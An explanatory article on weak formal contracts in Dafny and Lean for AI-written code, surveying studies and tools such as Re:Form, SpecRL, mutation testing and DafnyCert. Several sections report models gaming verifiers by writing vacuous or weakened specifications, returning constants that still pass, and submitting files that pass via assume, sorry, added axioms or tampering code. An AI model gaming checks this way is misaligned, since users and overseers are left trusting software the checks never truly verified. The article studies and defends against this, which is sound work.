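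Ma and colleagues also had the model fix real bugs in Python projects. It wrote a program meant to capture the required behaviour in verifiable form, and a patch for the project. After training, 88.1% of the programs passed the verifier and 72.5% of the patches passed the project's hidden tests. The verifier never checked the patches, so faulty patches could explain part of that gap, as could weak contracts.

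### When the model writes the contract

Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, studied the second case. They gave models a finished Dafny program without its contract and had them write the preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. The models, from the Qwen2.5 family, had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. They first learned from 3,000 worked examples, a stage called fine-tuning, and then trained by reinforcement learning with the reward

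R₁ = r(compiles) + r(verifies).

Since the code is fixed, the easiest way to pass is to specify less of what it does. The models learned to leave out clauses that Dafny couldn't prove and to write others that were true of any program, such as `ensures "abc" == "abc"`. For a program that finds a princess in a grid, one model's postcondition didn't mention the princess and required only that both coordinates of the result be at least −1 and less than the width of the grid.

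Yan and colleagues then added a third term,

R₂ = R₁ + r(at least as strong as the reference),

which the model earns when Dafny can prove both implications in the strength ordering from the first section. An empty postcondition fails this test unless the reference is just as empty, and an impossible precondition fails it too.

The table shows results on 512 held-out programs for the smallest and largest models. The last column divides the third by the second.

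| Model and training | Verified | At least as strong as the reference | Strong share of those verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, fine-tuned only | 33.6% | 18.0% | 54% |
| 0.5B, R₁ | 92.8% | 20.7% | 22% |
| 0.5B, R₂ | 65.8% | 30.1% | 46% |
| 14B, fine-tuned only | 62.9% | 34.2% | 54% |
| 14B, R₁ | 92.6% | 37.3% | 40% |
| 14B, R₂ | 85.9% | 55.3% | 64% |

With R₁, the 14B model's verification rate rose by almost 30 percentage points, but its share of strong contracts rose by only 3. With R₂, fewer contracts verified than with R₁ but far more were strong, so judging by verification rate alone would have wrongly favored R₁.

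Yan and colleagues use the princess program to show what R₂ achieves. The model trained with R₂ wrote a contract that covers both outcomes. It requires that there be no princess if both coordinates are −1, and that the coordinates give her position if neither is −1. Yan and colleagues describe this contract as strictly stronger than the reference, but as printed it does not constrain results in which exactly one coordinate is −1, so a program that always returned (−1, 0) would satisfy it.

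### Scoring contracts by the wrong results they reject

R₂ depends on the reference contract, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for this dataset. Once a model's contract is as strong as the reference, the model has no incentive to improve it. SpecRL, by Huang and colleagues, illustrates this with a method that searches a list for a name and returns true or false. The reference contract says that if the result is true, the name is in the list, so a method that always returned false would satisfy it. A model trained with a reward like R₂ added that the result must be true if the *first* item matches. This earned the full reward, although the contract still allowed the method to return false when the match came later in the list.

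SpecRL replaces the reference with a collection of wrong results. Its builders run the program on sample inputs and have a language model alter the outputs, giving about 12 wrong input-output pairs per program. The reward is

r = 0.05e + 0.15c + 0.30v + 0.50 × (wrong results rejected / all wrong results),

where e, c and v are 1 if the answer contains usable Dafny code, compiles and verifies. Each term counts only if the answer has passed the earlier stages. In the search example, the reference contract rejects 2 of 8 wrong results, the contract with the first-item clause rejects 5, and SpecRL's contract, which makes the result true exactly when the name is in the list, rejects all 8. Adding a precondition doesn't help the model, because a contract can't reject a wrong result for an input that it excludes.

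An answer containing an empty clause such as `ensures true` or `requires false` scores 0 overall. Without this rule, `ensures true` would score 0.50 for verifying, while a serious contract that Dafny couldn't prove would score only 0.20. The rule must also cover disguised versions such as `ensures "abc" == "abc"`, which would still score 0.50 if the rule matched only the literal text.

Huang and colleagues removed one term at a time from the training of a 1.5B model to see what each contributes. They tested the model on programs much longer than the training programs, averaging 227 lines and nearly six methods.

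| Training of the 1.5B model | Verified | Wrong results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 1.7% | 17.8% |
| Full SpecRL reward | 4.4% | 22.2% |
| Without the wrong-results term | Below 4.4% | 19.1% |
| Without the verification term | Below 1.7% | 29.4% |

The wrong-results term guards against postconditions like `true`, and the verification term guards against postconditions like `false`. Without the verification term, the model wrote contracts that rejected many results but that Dafny couldn't prove.

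The 7B model trained with SpecRL rejected 24.3% of the wrong results, so it still accepted about three-quarters of them. A model trained with a reward like R₂ rejected 17.6%, and one that was only fine-tuned rejected 18.2%. The verifier also passed more of the SpecRL model's programs, 10.4% compared with about 5.4% for the fine-tuned model. Huang and colleagues attribute this increase to the stronger contracts, which make calling methods easier to verify.

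Re:Form and SpecRL both judge a contract against existing code, so if the code has a bug, the most accurate contract describes the bug. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an English description instead. It rewards a model for writing Lean specifications that accept the outputs of a separate reference solution and reject incorrect outputs. Language-model judges screen out specifications that merely restate an algorithm. This training raised the share of test problems that a 27B model solved in at least one of four tries from 14.3% to 84.3%. The reward is still imperfect. Similar tests and judges had approved all 300 problems in the benchmark, but human reviewers then found errors in 21 of them. In nine cases, the specification and its executable version contained the same misunderstanding.

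### Models that were only prompted

Weak contracts also appear without any such training. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) tests seven open models on 11 problems from NL2VC-60, its new collection of 60 contest problems. The models wrote both the contract and the program from an English description. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, produced a verified program for 10 of the 11 problems when it could see Dafny's error messages. But tests written by competitive programmers exposed "several instances" in which a verified program had a weak contract and gave wrong answers, for example by returning a constant. The study gives no count, and with 11 problems even a few cases could change the results considerably.

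The Re:Form results suggest that the reward makes the problem worse. GPT-4o, which had no training on the task, passed the verifier on only 12.1% of the programs, but 58% of its verified contracts were at least as strong as the reference. The figure was 54% for the fine-tuned models and 22% to 40% for the models trained with R₁. GPT-4o may have succeeded mainly on easy programs, where a strong contract is also easy to prove, so this comparison is only suggestive.

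Prompts can produce the same result by accident, as the example without a postcondition did in the study by Vempaty and colleagues.

There is less evidence from agents doing practical work. The clearest case is the database that stopped storing data, although its checks were tests rather than proofs. It still shows that an agent can end up with such a program through repeated attempts, without further training. Ma and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies that found models writing weakened specifications.

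### Small models, short tasks and the question of intent

None of these studies trained a frontier model. The largest models in Re:Form and SpecRL, which measured the effect best, had 14 and 7 billion parameters. In Re:Form, R₁ did less damage to the 14B model, where 40% of verified contracts were strong, than to the smallest, where 22% were. More capable models may be able to pass without weakening the contract as often, or the 14B model may simply have started with more programs it could already handle. Most of the training tasks were short, and an agent that spends hours on a large project has many more ways to satisfy a check.

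The studies offer no evidence that the models knew what the user wanted and chose to do something else, which is what the word "hacking" suggests. Yan and colleagues trained their models to output code without written reasoning, so there is no record of a plan to inspect. Tan's examples can be explained without assuming such a choice, since the training made short, high-scoring answers more likely and `result := 0` was one of them.

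### Whether the verifier was at fault

Tan concludes that the verifier's reward did not fail, because it "optimized exactly the formal objective it was given". This is plainly right for Cowbell Packing, where the contract required a result of at least 0, the program returned 0, and Dafny correctly accepted it.

Some training fails because the checker is faulty. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) treats such defects as a separate class of loophole and proposes fuzzing the checker before training. One example is a checker that accepts printed output as evidence that a function works. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately weakened checkers while an exact checker scored the same answers. In every repeat of the main experiment, the model scored lower on the exact checker than a model trained against it. Tan's thesis can give examples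 of hacking but not a rate, because there was no second, complete contract for each task to provide an exact score.

Even when the objective is to blame, the part that needs repair can differ. In Tan's experiment, the contracts had missing clauses, so someone had to fix or remove them. In Re:Form, the model wrote the contract itself, so there was no faulty contract to fix. The mistake was rewarding verification alone, and adding another term to the reward fixed it. A better verifier would not have helped in either case. Lean would also accept `result := 0` for Cowbell Packing, because 0 ≥ 0 is just as easy to prove there.

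## Testing whether a specification is strong enough

Tan learned that the Cowbell Packing contract was weak only after reading a program that exploited it. Several methods can find a missing clause earlier. Some need finished code, while others need only the contract and a few examples. Their results range from how a contract treats a handful of outputs to a fact about every allowed input.

### Scoring a contract on examples

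The simplest test checks a specification against inputs with known correct outputs. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) uses this test to score soundness and completeness. To test soundness, a script replaces the method's body with an assignment of the correct output and has Dafny check the postcondition. The script then alters the output in up to five ways and repeats the check. The completeness score is the share of altered outputs that the postcondition rejects.

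For sorting, take the input [2,1,2], whose correct output is [1,2,2], and three possible contracts:

| Altered output | Ascending | Ascending, same length, same set of values | Ascending permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2], one element dropped | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| [5,1,2,2], one element added | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| [1,1,2], one element changed | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
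| Completeness score | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |

The scores depend on the alterations. For array outputs, Lahiri's script drops or inserts an element but never changes one. Both alterations change the length, so the script would give the middle contract a perfect score. The choice of input also matters, because the middle contract's fault doesn't show on [3,1,2].

Lahiri applied the script to 64 Dafny contracts that people had already labelled as strong, weak or wrong. With a few exceptions, the strong ones scored above 0.66 and the weak ones below. In at least three of the exceptions, the label was mistaken. The common-elements contract from earlier scored 0.6, although reviewers had called it strong. Another contract was for the largest difference between any two elements of a list. It required only that no difference exceed the result, so for [3,1,2] it accepted 100 as well as the correct answer,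 2.

The soundness check also failed for a few correct contracts because someone had miscopied the examples. One example gave the cube of 5 as 25. A failed check therefore shows only that the contract and the example disagree, and a person has to find out which is wrong.

Lahiri uses the verifier because a running program can't check claims about all integers. But a verifier can fail to prove something true, so a rejected output might still be acceptable. Lahiri considers this unlikely, because the script scores completeness only after Dafny has accepted the correct outputs, and the new claim differs from the old one in a single value. Getting Dafny to accept the correct outputs can also be difficult. For instance, to confirm that a contract about primes accepts 97, the solver has to rule out every smaller divisor. Such proofs and problems reading the files kept the script from handling the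 other 89 contracts in the collection.

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) uses similar tests to correct a model's contracts. Once Dafny has verified the model's code, the system runs Dafny on assertions that should fail, and has the model try again if any of them pass. On one task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that was too weak in one attempt, too strong in another and correct in a third. Dafny verified the method body each time, and only the tests exposed the two faulty postconditions. By the end, 106 of the 110 contracts were logically equivalent to an expert's.

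### Changing the program and keeping the contract

If the code already exists, a tool can test the contract by keeping it fixed and introducing small faults into the code. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) uses 40 kinds of change, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, deleting a statement or using the wrong variable. Thirty of these come from tools for other languages, and the other ten from bug fixes in public Dafny projects. If Dafny still verifies the changed code, the contract may be missing a clause.

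In one study, researchers generated 118,458 mutants of 794 programs, and 30,459 survived. On average, a program's contracts caught 82% of the mutants that gave a clear result. One person then spent eight hours examining 284 survivors from 24 files. Of these, 77 exposed a total of five weak contracts, 157 behaved exactly like the original program, and 50 remained unclear. One weak contract, for inserting a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid search tree but not to contain the new value, so a method that returned the tree unchanged would pass.

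Mutants that behave like the original are the main difficulty with this method. In a sort that swaps neighbours when the left one is larger, a mutant might also swap them when they are equal. The sorted list of integers is the same either way, so even a perfect contract accepts the mutant, and someone has to work out that the contract is not at fault.

A weak postcondition can also get a good mutation score. A mutant normally keeps the original loop invariants, and Dafny rejects it if the change breaks one of them, even if the result would still satisfy the postcondition. An agent writing its own code doesn't keep those invariants, so they don't prevent a trivial program from passing.

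The same test can be done by hand on large systems. Silva and colleagues recount the case of IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny. Its code handled each client request exactly once, even if the request arrived twice, but its specification didn't require that. In 2017, researchers disabled the removal of duplicate requests with a small patch, and the system still verified.

*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) mutates the contract instead. It makes a clause stricter and verifies the unchanged code again. If the proof succeeds, the code guarantees more than the original contract required. According to Amaral and colleagues, this exposed two faults in the contracts of 14 methods. IronSpec also includes automatic sanity checks and a way to write proofs that test a specification. Silva and colleagues credit it with finding ten specification bugs in six verified systems.

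A stricter clause can verify even if the person doesn't want it. If code that searches an array happens to return the first match, a contract that requires the first match will verify, even though the caller may accept any match. The test can also miss a gap in the contract. If the contract for a sort requires only ascending order, the code probably lacks the invariants needed to prove that the output is a permutation of the input, so adding that clause makes verification fail even if the code is correct.

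### Tracing what the proof used

A third approach uses a proof that has already succeeded. When the solver proves a claim, it can also return an unsatisfiable core, a set of facts from its query that is enough for the proof. Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, label each statement and clause so that Dafny can list those that don't appear in the core.

| What the proof didn't use | What this suggests |
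|---|---|
| An assignment or return statement | The contract doesn't constrain it, or the program never reaches it |
| A precondition of the method | The method doesn't need it |
| The claim that Dafny was proving | The assumptions contradict each other, or the program never reaches that point |

For the binary search without an `ensures` clause, Dafny lists the return statements as "Unused by proof". For the unimplemented `Find` method with the impossible contract, it warns that the caller's assertion was proved from contradictory assumptions.

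The feature is built into Dafny but is off by default. The option `--warn-contradictory-assumptions` reports proofs that hold only because of a contradiction, and `--warn-redundant-assumptions` reports preconditions that no proof needed. With either option on, `--log-format text` also lists the unused statements. According to a post on Dafny's blog, the feature adds around 30% to verification time.

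Tomb and Joshi measured the overhead on four collections of Dafny code, three of them from Amazon's public projects or Dafny's standard library. Average time per proof rose by 20% to 73%, mainly because a few difficult proofs became much slower, while the median hardly changed. Failed proofs increased from 6 to 28 out of about 22,800. About three-quarters of the roughly 700 warnings were about redundant assumptions or assertions. People can delete these to tidy the code, but they seldom point to a missing clause.

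Tomb and Joshi report almost no false alarms, but the analysis can miss gaps because the solver doesn't guarantee the smallest possible core, so an irrelevant statement can end up in it. *ProofPulse* (2026), a newer tool for Dafny, can shrink the core, which reduces this problem. In a test on 252 programs written by language models, all the preconditions it flagged were flagged correctly, but it was less accurate on postconditions.

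Even a perfect core can't reveal every weak contract. For example, a method might return the larger of two numbers, `a` and `b`, under a contract that requires only a result of at least `a`. The code returns `a` if `a ≥ b`, and `b` otherwise. The proof needs both return statements, so the report shows full coverage, even though a program that always returned `a` would also satisfy the contract.

### Proving that two results must agree

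For a contract to admit at most one output, any two acceptable outputs for the same input must be equal:

Q(x, y₁) ∧ Q(x, y₂) ⇒ y₁ = y₂, for every allowed x.

A verifier can try to prove, for all inputs at once, that a postcondition allows only one output per input. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) does this by generating a short Dafny method that picks an arbitrary value, assumes it satisfies the postcondition, calls the program and asserts that the program returned the same value. Dafny checks the call using only the program's contract, so it can prove the assertion only if the contract allows no other value. The contract for the larger of two numbers fails because, for a = 2 and b = 5, it accepts both 5 and 7.

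When Zeng and colleagues ran the check on three older benchmarks, 76% of the examples passed in Dafny-Synthesis, 61% in CloverBench and 43% in DafnyBench. The examples that failed may still have strong specifications, since a proof can fail because the solver lacks a hint. The DafnyBench paper also never claimed that the benchmark's contracts were complete.

Some failures came from the check itself. One method squares every element of an array, and its contract admits exactly one result, yet the check failed. Dafny couldn't tell whether the arbitrary array existed before the call, so it couldn't rule out that the call had changed it. Silva and colleagues avoid this in DafnyCert by calling the method twice. For the integer square root from earlier, the extra method, called a harness, looks roughly like this:

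```dafny
method CheckSquareRoot(N1: nat, N2: nat) returns (r1: nat, r2: nat)
  requires N1 == N2
  ensures r1 == r2
{
  r1 := SquareRoot(N1);
  r2 := SquareRoot(N2);
}
```

The contract requires r·r ≤ N < (r+1)·(r+1). If r1 were smaller than r2, then r1 + 1 would be at most r2, which gives

N < (r1+1)² ≤ r2² ≤ N.

No number is smaller than itself, so r1 can't be smaller than r2, and by the same argument r2 can't be smaller than r1. The proof fails without the clause N < (r+1)·(r+1), as it should, because the contract would then accept 0, 1, 2 and 3 for N = 10.

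Sorting takes more work because the verifier has to prove that two ascending lists are identical if they contain the same elements the same number of times. This generally requires induction.

### DafnyCert's two certificates

The harness can prove that a contract is strong, but a failed proof doesn't show that the contract is weak. DafnyCert, which Silva and colleagues published in November 2026, adds a second kind of evidence for when the proof fails.

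A certificate of strength contains the harness and the original program, and Dafny verifies both. An infeasible contract would pass the harness because no outputs satisfy it, so none can disagree. Verifying the program rules this out by proving that the contract can be met. A vacuous contract, whose precondition no input satisfies, would still pass both checks, so DafnyCert adds `assert false` to the end of the harness and runs Dafny again. If Dafny proves the assertion, the precondition is impossible and DafnyCert rejects the certificate. This catches most vacuous contracts but may miss some, because Dafny can fail to detect a contradiction.

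A certificate of weakness contains a second program and an input. Dafny proves that both programs meet the contract, but they produce different outputs when run on the input, so the contract allows at least two outputs for the same input.

The `AddMinimumRungs` method in VeriEquivBench takes the heights of a ladder's rungs and the longest step a climber can manage, and calculates how many more rungs the climber needs to reach the top. The benchmark labelled the method's contract strong, but the postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0. DafnyCert replaced the whole body with `result := 0`, which Dafny verified. When DafnyCert ran both programs on a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returned 462 and the replacement returned 0.

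DafnyCert first tries to prove the harness. If that fails, it looks for a certificate of weakness:

1. Hypothesis generates up to 200 inputs that satisfy the precondition, and DafnyCert records the original program's outputs.
2. An extended version of MutDafny creates mutants, and Dafny discards those that don't meet the contract.
3. DafnyCert runs each remaining mutant on the same inputs until one produces a different output.

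The third step automates work that took a person eight hours in the MutDafny study. A mutant that behaves like the original never produces a different output, so nobody has to inspect it.

The second step takes most of the time, because Dafny has to verify every mutant. Silva and colleagues therefore measured which changes were worth trying, on a sample of 491 methods that included 431 weak contracts:

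| Changes tried | Weak contracts exposed | Mutants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole body with default values | 68.7% | 0.6% |
| The same, plus one other kind of change | 84.5% | 1.4% |
| The 12 kinds that DafnyCert uses | 93.7% | 22.7% |
| All available kinds | 93.7% | 100% |

Returning a default value, such as 0, false or an empty list, exposed more than two-thirds of the weak contracts. This crude change doesn't depend on how the original program works. The proportion exposed may be lower in other samples, since many contracts in this one were deliberately incomplete.

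DafnyCert's input generator recognises common preconditions, such as the ladder method's requirement of strictly ascending heights, and directly builds inputs that satisfy them. This raised the share of methods with at least one usable input from 87.8% to 96.4%.

DafnyCert produced certificates for 3,570 of 3,910 methods (91.3%) without help. It certified 515 of the 587 strong contracts and 3,055 of the 3,323 weak ones. Silva and colleagues completed four of the remaining 340 by hand and gave the rest to a Claude Code agent running Claude Sonnet 5, which finished all 336 for $90, or 27 cents each. The agent's certificates had to pass the same automatic checks, including checks for tampering, so nobody had to trust the agent.

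DafnyCert missed 72 strong contracts and 268 weak ones, for different reasons. On the strong contracts, Dafny usually stopped without a proof within seconds, and 59 of the completed proofs needed a lemma proved by induction, so more computing time would probably not have helped. For 107 of the weak contracts, the generator never found an input that satisfied the precondition.

### Accuracy and cost

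Silva and colleagues used the finished certificates to grade three tools on all 3,910 methods. VEB-Check, their name for the check from VeriEquivBench, labels a contract weak if it can't prove the contract strong. ProofPulse labels a contract strong if the proof used every line of the program.

| Tool | Proved strong | Proved weak | Correlation with the certified answer | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
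| VEB-Check | 453 | 0 | 0.66 | 2.1 hours |
| ProofPulse | 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 4.2 hours |
| DafnyCert | 515 | 3,055 | 0.90 | 58.0 hours |

The correlation would be 0 for guessing and 1 for a tool that was always right, and it counts a missing answer as a mistake. On the 3,570 methods for which every tool gave an answer, VEB-Check's correlation rose to 0.88, close to DafnyCert's 0.92, with a small fraction of the resources. DafnyCert's main advantage is that when it flags a contract as weak, it can usually supply a program and an input that prove the weakness and show an agent or a person which clause is missing.

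The comparison somewhat favours DafnyCert, because the dataset leaves out methods that DafnyCert's certificates can't handle. It also provides little evidence about large programs, because the benchmark problems are short and self-contained.

For 324 methods without a certificate, DafnyCert used the mutation score instead and called a contract weak if any mutant survived. This test was barely better than guessing, with a correlation of 0.10. It called 61 of the 72 strong contracts weak because mutants that behaved like the original had survived, so a surviving mutant is a poor reason to reject a contract, though still a good reason to check it.

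Time is less of an obstacle when checking a single contract than the total suggests. DafnyCert took a median of 2.6 seconds to prove a contract strong and 35 seconds to prove one weak.

### Searching for a second output by testing

Proofs about contracts take more effort in Lean, where the solver automates less of the proof. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* presents LeetProof, which instead tests the postcondition before anyone writes the program. It generates outputs for each example and checks whether the postcondition accepts any other than the expected one.

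One of its tasks is to decide whether a list is an ascending list that someone has rotated, like [3,1,2]. A model's first postcondition required the list to have this property if the result is true. The expected result for [1,2,3] is true, but the search immediately found that false also passes. A program that always returned false would therefore have met the specification. Changing "if" to "if and only if" fixed the postcondition.

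For larger outputs, LeetProof tries random values and then small changes to the expected output, such as flipping a true-or-false value, slightly changing a number, or deleting, inserting or changing a list element. Changing one element can turn [1,2,2] into [1,1,2], which reveals the weakness in the sorting contract that Lahiri's script would have passed. Unlike a failed proof, a second output that passes is conclusive evidence that the postcondition accepts more than one output, because Lean has evaluated the postcondition on it.

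A postcondition that contains "there exists" is harder to evaluate, because a tester can't try every integer before concluding that none fits. LeetProof looks for bounds in the formula. If the integer must be a position in a list, for example, LeetProof only has to try the positions from 0 to the end.

The researchers also tested the reference specifications of two Lean benchmarks. With generated values alone, they found 13 faults in VERINA and 18 in CLEVER. The VERINA tests took nine minutes, while an AI prover took about eight hours to compare the same references with newly written specifications, but the prover found three faults that the tests missed.

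The tests missed far more in CLEVER, where the agents' audit described earlier found 80 faulty references. Tests can expose a fault only if someone supplies an input that triggers it, and some of those references fail only on unusual inputs, such as an empty list. Similarly, three of LeetProof's own specifications demanded too much in rare cases that the generated examples did not include.

The search for a second output also works only if the task has one right answer. It would reject a good specification for the common-elements task, where the elements can be in any order.

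### How common weak contracts are

The certificates contradict many of the labels benchmarks give their contracts. VeriEquivBench labels whole files, so Silva and colleagues compared only files with a single method. They certified 252 of the 359 contracts labelled strong (70.2%) as weak, and 88 of the 1,175 labelled weak as strong. They examined ten of those 88, and all ten matched their task descriptions.

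The labels are unreliable because of how Zeng and colleagues built the benchmark. A model first translated each task into a detailed contract, which they called strong. Most of these contracts didn't verify, so the model wrote a second version that did, which they called weak. The label therefore depends on which step produced the contract, not on what the contract requires. In five of the ten cases that Silva and colleagues examined, the "strong" version had no postcondition.

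Human labels were more accurate but still contained errors. In Dafny-Synthesis, where people had judged every contract, the certificates contradicted 20 of 218 labels. In 19 of those cases, people had labeled a weak contract strong.

| Contracts | Where they came from | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA, 189 | People curated them as references | 12 (6%) |
| CLEVER, 161 | People wrote them as references | At least 16 (10%) |
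| Dafny-Synthesis, 218 | Mostly older models, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 | 51 (23%) |
| VeriEquivBench, 3,692 | A model, which wrote incomplete versions on purpose | 3,272 (89%) |

The last two rows add up to 3,323 weak contracts out of 3,910, or 85%. This share can't be generalized to other contracts, because the larger benchmark was designed to include incomplete ones. The dataset also leaves out 2,612 methods that Dafny couldn't verify. Strong contracts are harder to verify, so this probably removed more strong contracts than weak ones.

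The tests also differ between rows. The first two rows count contracts that accept a wrong answer, while the last two count every contract that allows more than one output, including those that allow several correct answers. None of the four measures how often a current model writes a weak contract for ordinary software. They show only that even carefully prepared references contain enough weak contracts to make checking worthwhile.

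### One output, but the wrong one

The descending-sort contract from the first section would pass the harness, and the proof of a correct descending sort would use the whole program, even though the person wanted ascending order. The harness compares the contract with itself and mutation compares it with the code, so neither checks the contract against the person's request.

Silva and colleagues found a contract like this in Dafny-Synthesis. People had labelled it weak. DafnyCert proved that it determines a single result, but that result isn't the one the task describes. The same thing happens when a model writes both the code and the contract. In the VeriEquivBench study, GPT-5 produced pairs that provably matched on 2.65% of new problems, the highest rate of the three models. But the matching pairs often solved a simplified version of the user's problem.

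Examples are the only tests here that can catch this, because their expected outputs come from the person. An example in which [3,1,2] gives [1,2,3] exposes the descending contract. Lahiri's script caught a similar mistake when GPT-4 chose the wrong interpretation of the earlier remove-duplicates task. But a contract can agree with every example and still require the wrong result for an input that nobody included.

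### An order of checks before handing over a contract

A person about to give a contract to an agent usually has no program to mutate and no proof to trace, so the checks that need only the contract come first, starting with those that take the least work.

1. **Try a few examples.** Write down some inputs with their correct outputs, including an empty input, repeated values and ties. The precondition should allow each input, and the postcondition should accept each output. This is the only step that can show that the contract describes the wrong task, so a person should supply the outputs.
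2. **Try trivial programs.** Have the verifier check a body that returns 0, false or an empty list, and another that returns the input unchanged. If one passes and isn't a correct solution, the contract is missing a clause.
3. **Look for other outputs.** Alter the correct outputs by dropping, adding, changing and reordering elements, and read every altered output that the contract accepts. Some may be correct.
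4. **Try to prove that two results agree.** If the task has several right answers, compare the results in a way that ignores the differences that don't matter, for example as sets when order is irrelevant. If the proof fails, an agent can look for either the missing lemma or two results that differ.
5. **Check again when the code arrives.** Turn on Dafny's warnings about unused and contradictory assumptions, look at the statements that the proof didn't use, and run mutants of the parts that matter most.

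Each new clause should go through the first step again, since it may reject a correct result or make the contract impossible to meet.

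## What a passed proof still takes for granted

Even when a sorting contract has passed all these tests and Dafny accepts the file an agent returns, the result depends on the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a passed check to show that the running code meets its contract. The file must contain a real proof of the original contract. If the proof is about a model of the program, the model must match the code that runs. The operating system, network and libraries must behave as assumed in the proof, and the verifier must not have a bug that makes it accept an invalid proof.

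### Files that pass without a proof

Verifiers let people postpone parts of a proof, which is useful in unfinished work. In Dafny, a programmer can write `assume E`, and the verifier then takes E as true. For `assert E`, the condition that must hold beforehand was E ∧ Q. For `assume E` it is only

E ⇒ Q.

If E is `false`, this is true for every Q. A method whose whole body is `assume false` therefore meets any postcondition, including the full sorting contract. A checker has to reject this and several related constructs:

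| What the checker must reject | In Dafny | In Lean |
|---|---|---|
| A claim without a proof | `assume`, or a lemma marked `{:axiom}` | `sorry`, or a new `axiom` |
| Code that escapes the check | `{:verify false}`, or a method without a body | A theorem that never went through the kernel |
| A different task | An edited contract or helper predicate | An edited theorem or definition |

DafnyCert has to deal with all of these, because its certificates can come from a mutation tool, a person or an AI agent. Silva and colleagues therefore wrote a validator that trusts none of them. A certificate has marked regions for generated code, and everything outside them comes from a template. The validator makes four checks on every certificate:

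1. The marked regions exist and are well formed.
2. With the regions emptied, the file is identical, byte for byte, to a template that the validator generates afresh from the original source.
3. The regions contain no `assume`, and no lemma, method or function that Dafny would take on trust.
4. Dafny verifies the complete file again.

The remaining checks concern the certificate's own claim, such as whether the two programs in a certificate of weakness really produce different outputs.

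A team can use the same four checks on ordinary code. The template would hold the contract for `Sort`, with one region for the body and another for helper lemmas. The byte comparison rejects even an extra space in the contract, but the team doesn't have to judge whether a reworded contract still means the same thing.

With this arrangement, a bug in whatever produces certificates can cause a valid certificate to be lost, but it can't get an invalid one accepted. The trusted base shrinks to the validator and Dafny's verifier, plus Dafny's compiler for certificates of weakness, which involve running programs. Users of an agent's sorting method also depend on the compiler, because they will run the method.

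### Lean proofs from an untrusted source

Comparing text isn't enough in Lean, because a Lean file can run code while Lean builds it. Tactics are programs, and a file can define new ones, change what later lines of source code mean, or write to the disk. In the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean's developers distinguish honest submissions, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. They describe four checks, from weakest to strictest:

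| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Double check mark in the editor | Catches an unfinished proof of this theorem |
| `#print axioms` | Catches unfinished proofs in the lemmas it uses, and added axioms |
| `lean4checker` | Sends the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches tactics that insert unchecked theorems |
| `comparator` | Catches a changed theorem statement, and guards against code that tampers with the computer doing the check |

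An ordinary proof depends on at most three standard axioms: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If the proof relies on anything unfinished, it also depends on `sorryAx`.

The axiom list also shows when a proof relies on native evaluation, in which Lean runs compiled code and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a case where the compiled code was wrong. For one unusual request to extract a substring, Lean's logical definition gave the empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire original. Together, the two results implied that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The bug was not in the kernel, and the extra axiom appeared in the list. Lean's developers fixed the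 mismatch within five days.

Comparator, the strictest check, works from two files. The person writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem with a placeholder for the proof, and the agent submits a solution file. Lean's *Comparator* describes the procedure:

1. Build both files in a sandbox, which limits what their code can change.
2. Export the resulting definitions and proofs as plain data.
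3. Confirm that everything the theorem's statement refers to is the same in both files.
4. Confirm that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. Run the solution through Lean's kernel again and, if the person wants, through nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

The third step serves the same purpose as DafnyCert's template, but it compares definitions after Lean has processed them. Keeping the theorem's text unchanged therefore does not help a file pass if the file changes what its source code means.

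Comparator gives less protection when the agent also writes the program, because the challenge must then leave a definition open. In one example, the agent must supply a number `large` and prove that 37 < `large`, and Comparator accepts 38 or any larger number. If a challenge asks whether a conjecture is true or false, an agent can define its answer as the conjecture itself and prove that the two are equivalent. This is again a weak specification, and the instructions require such solutions to be checked further, possibly by a person.

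Checking a theorem's axioms also won't reveal that the theorem assumes what it should prove. "If this method sorts correctly, then it sorts correctly" can be proved without any suspicious axiom. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes this problem in a project to translate a long mathematical proof into Lean automatically. On 15 April the team found that an omitted proof had left `sorryAx` among a theorem's axioms, and it added an automatic audit. On 26 April it found hypotheses that assumed the conclusion. In May it found unproved obligations under names such as "Bridge" and "Package". The project eventually had five automatic checks for shortcuts and changed statements. One compares the words in a theorem's hypotheses with those in its conclusion, though a hypothesis that states the conclusion in different words could presumably pass. A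 protected challenge file would prevent such hypotheses in the final theorem, but not in intermediate theorems whose statements the agent writes.

### When the proof is about a model of the code

Most existing software isn't written in Dafny or Lean, so an agent often writes a model of it and proves theorems about the model. In a September 2026 case discussed by Tolmach and Klaus, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 formalise the Claude Agent SDK, mostly in Lean, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but object to treating the proofs as evidence that the remaining code is correct. The model is Claude's interpretation of the code, and if it leaves out an error path, the proofs will still pass.

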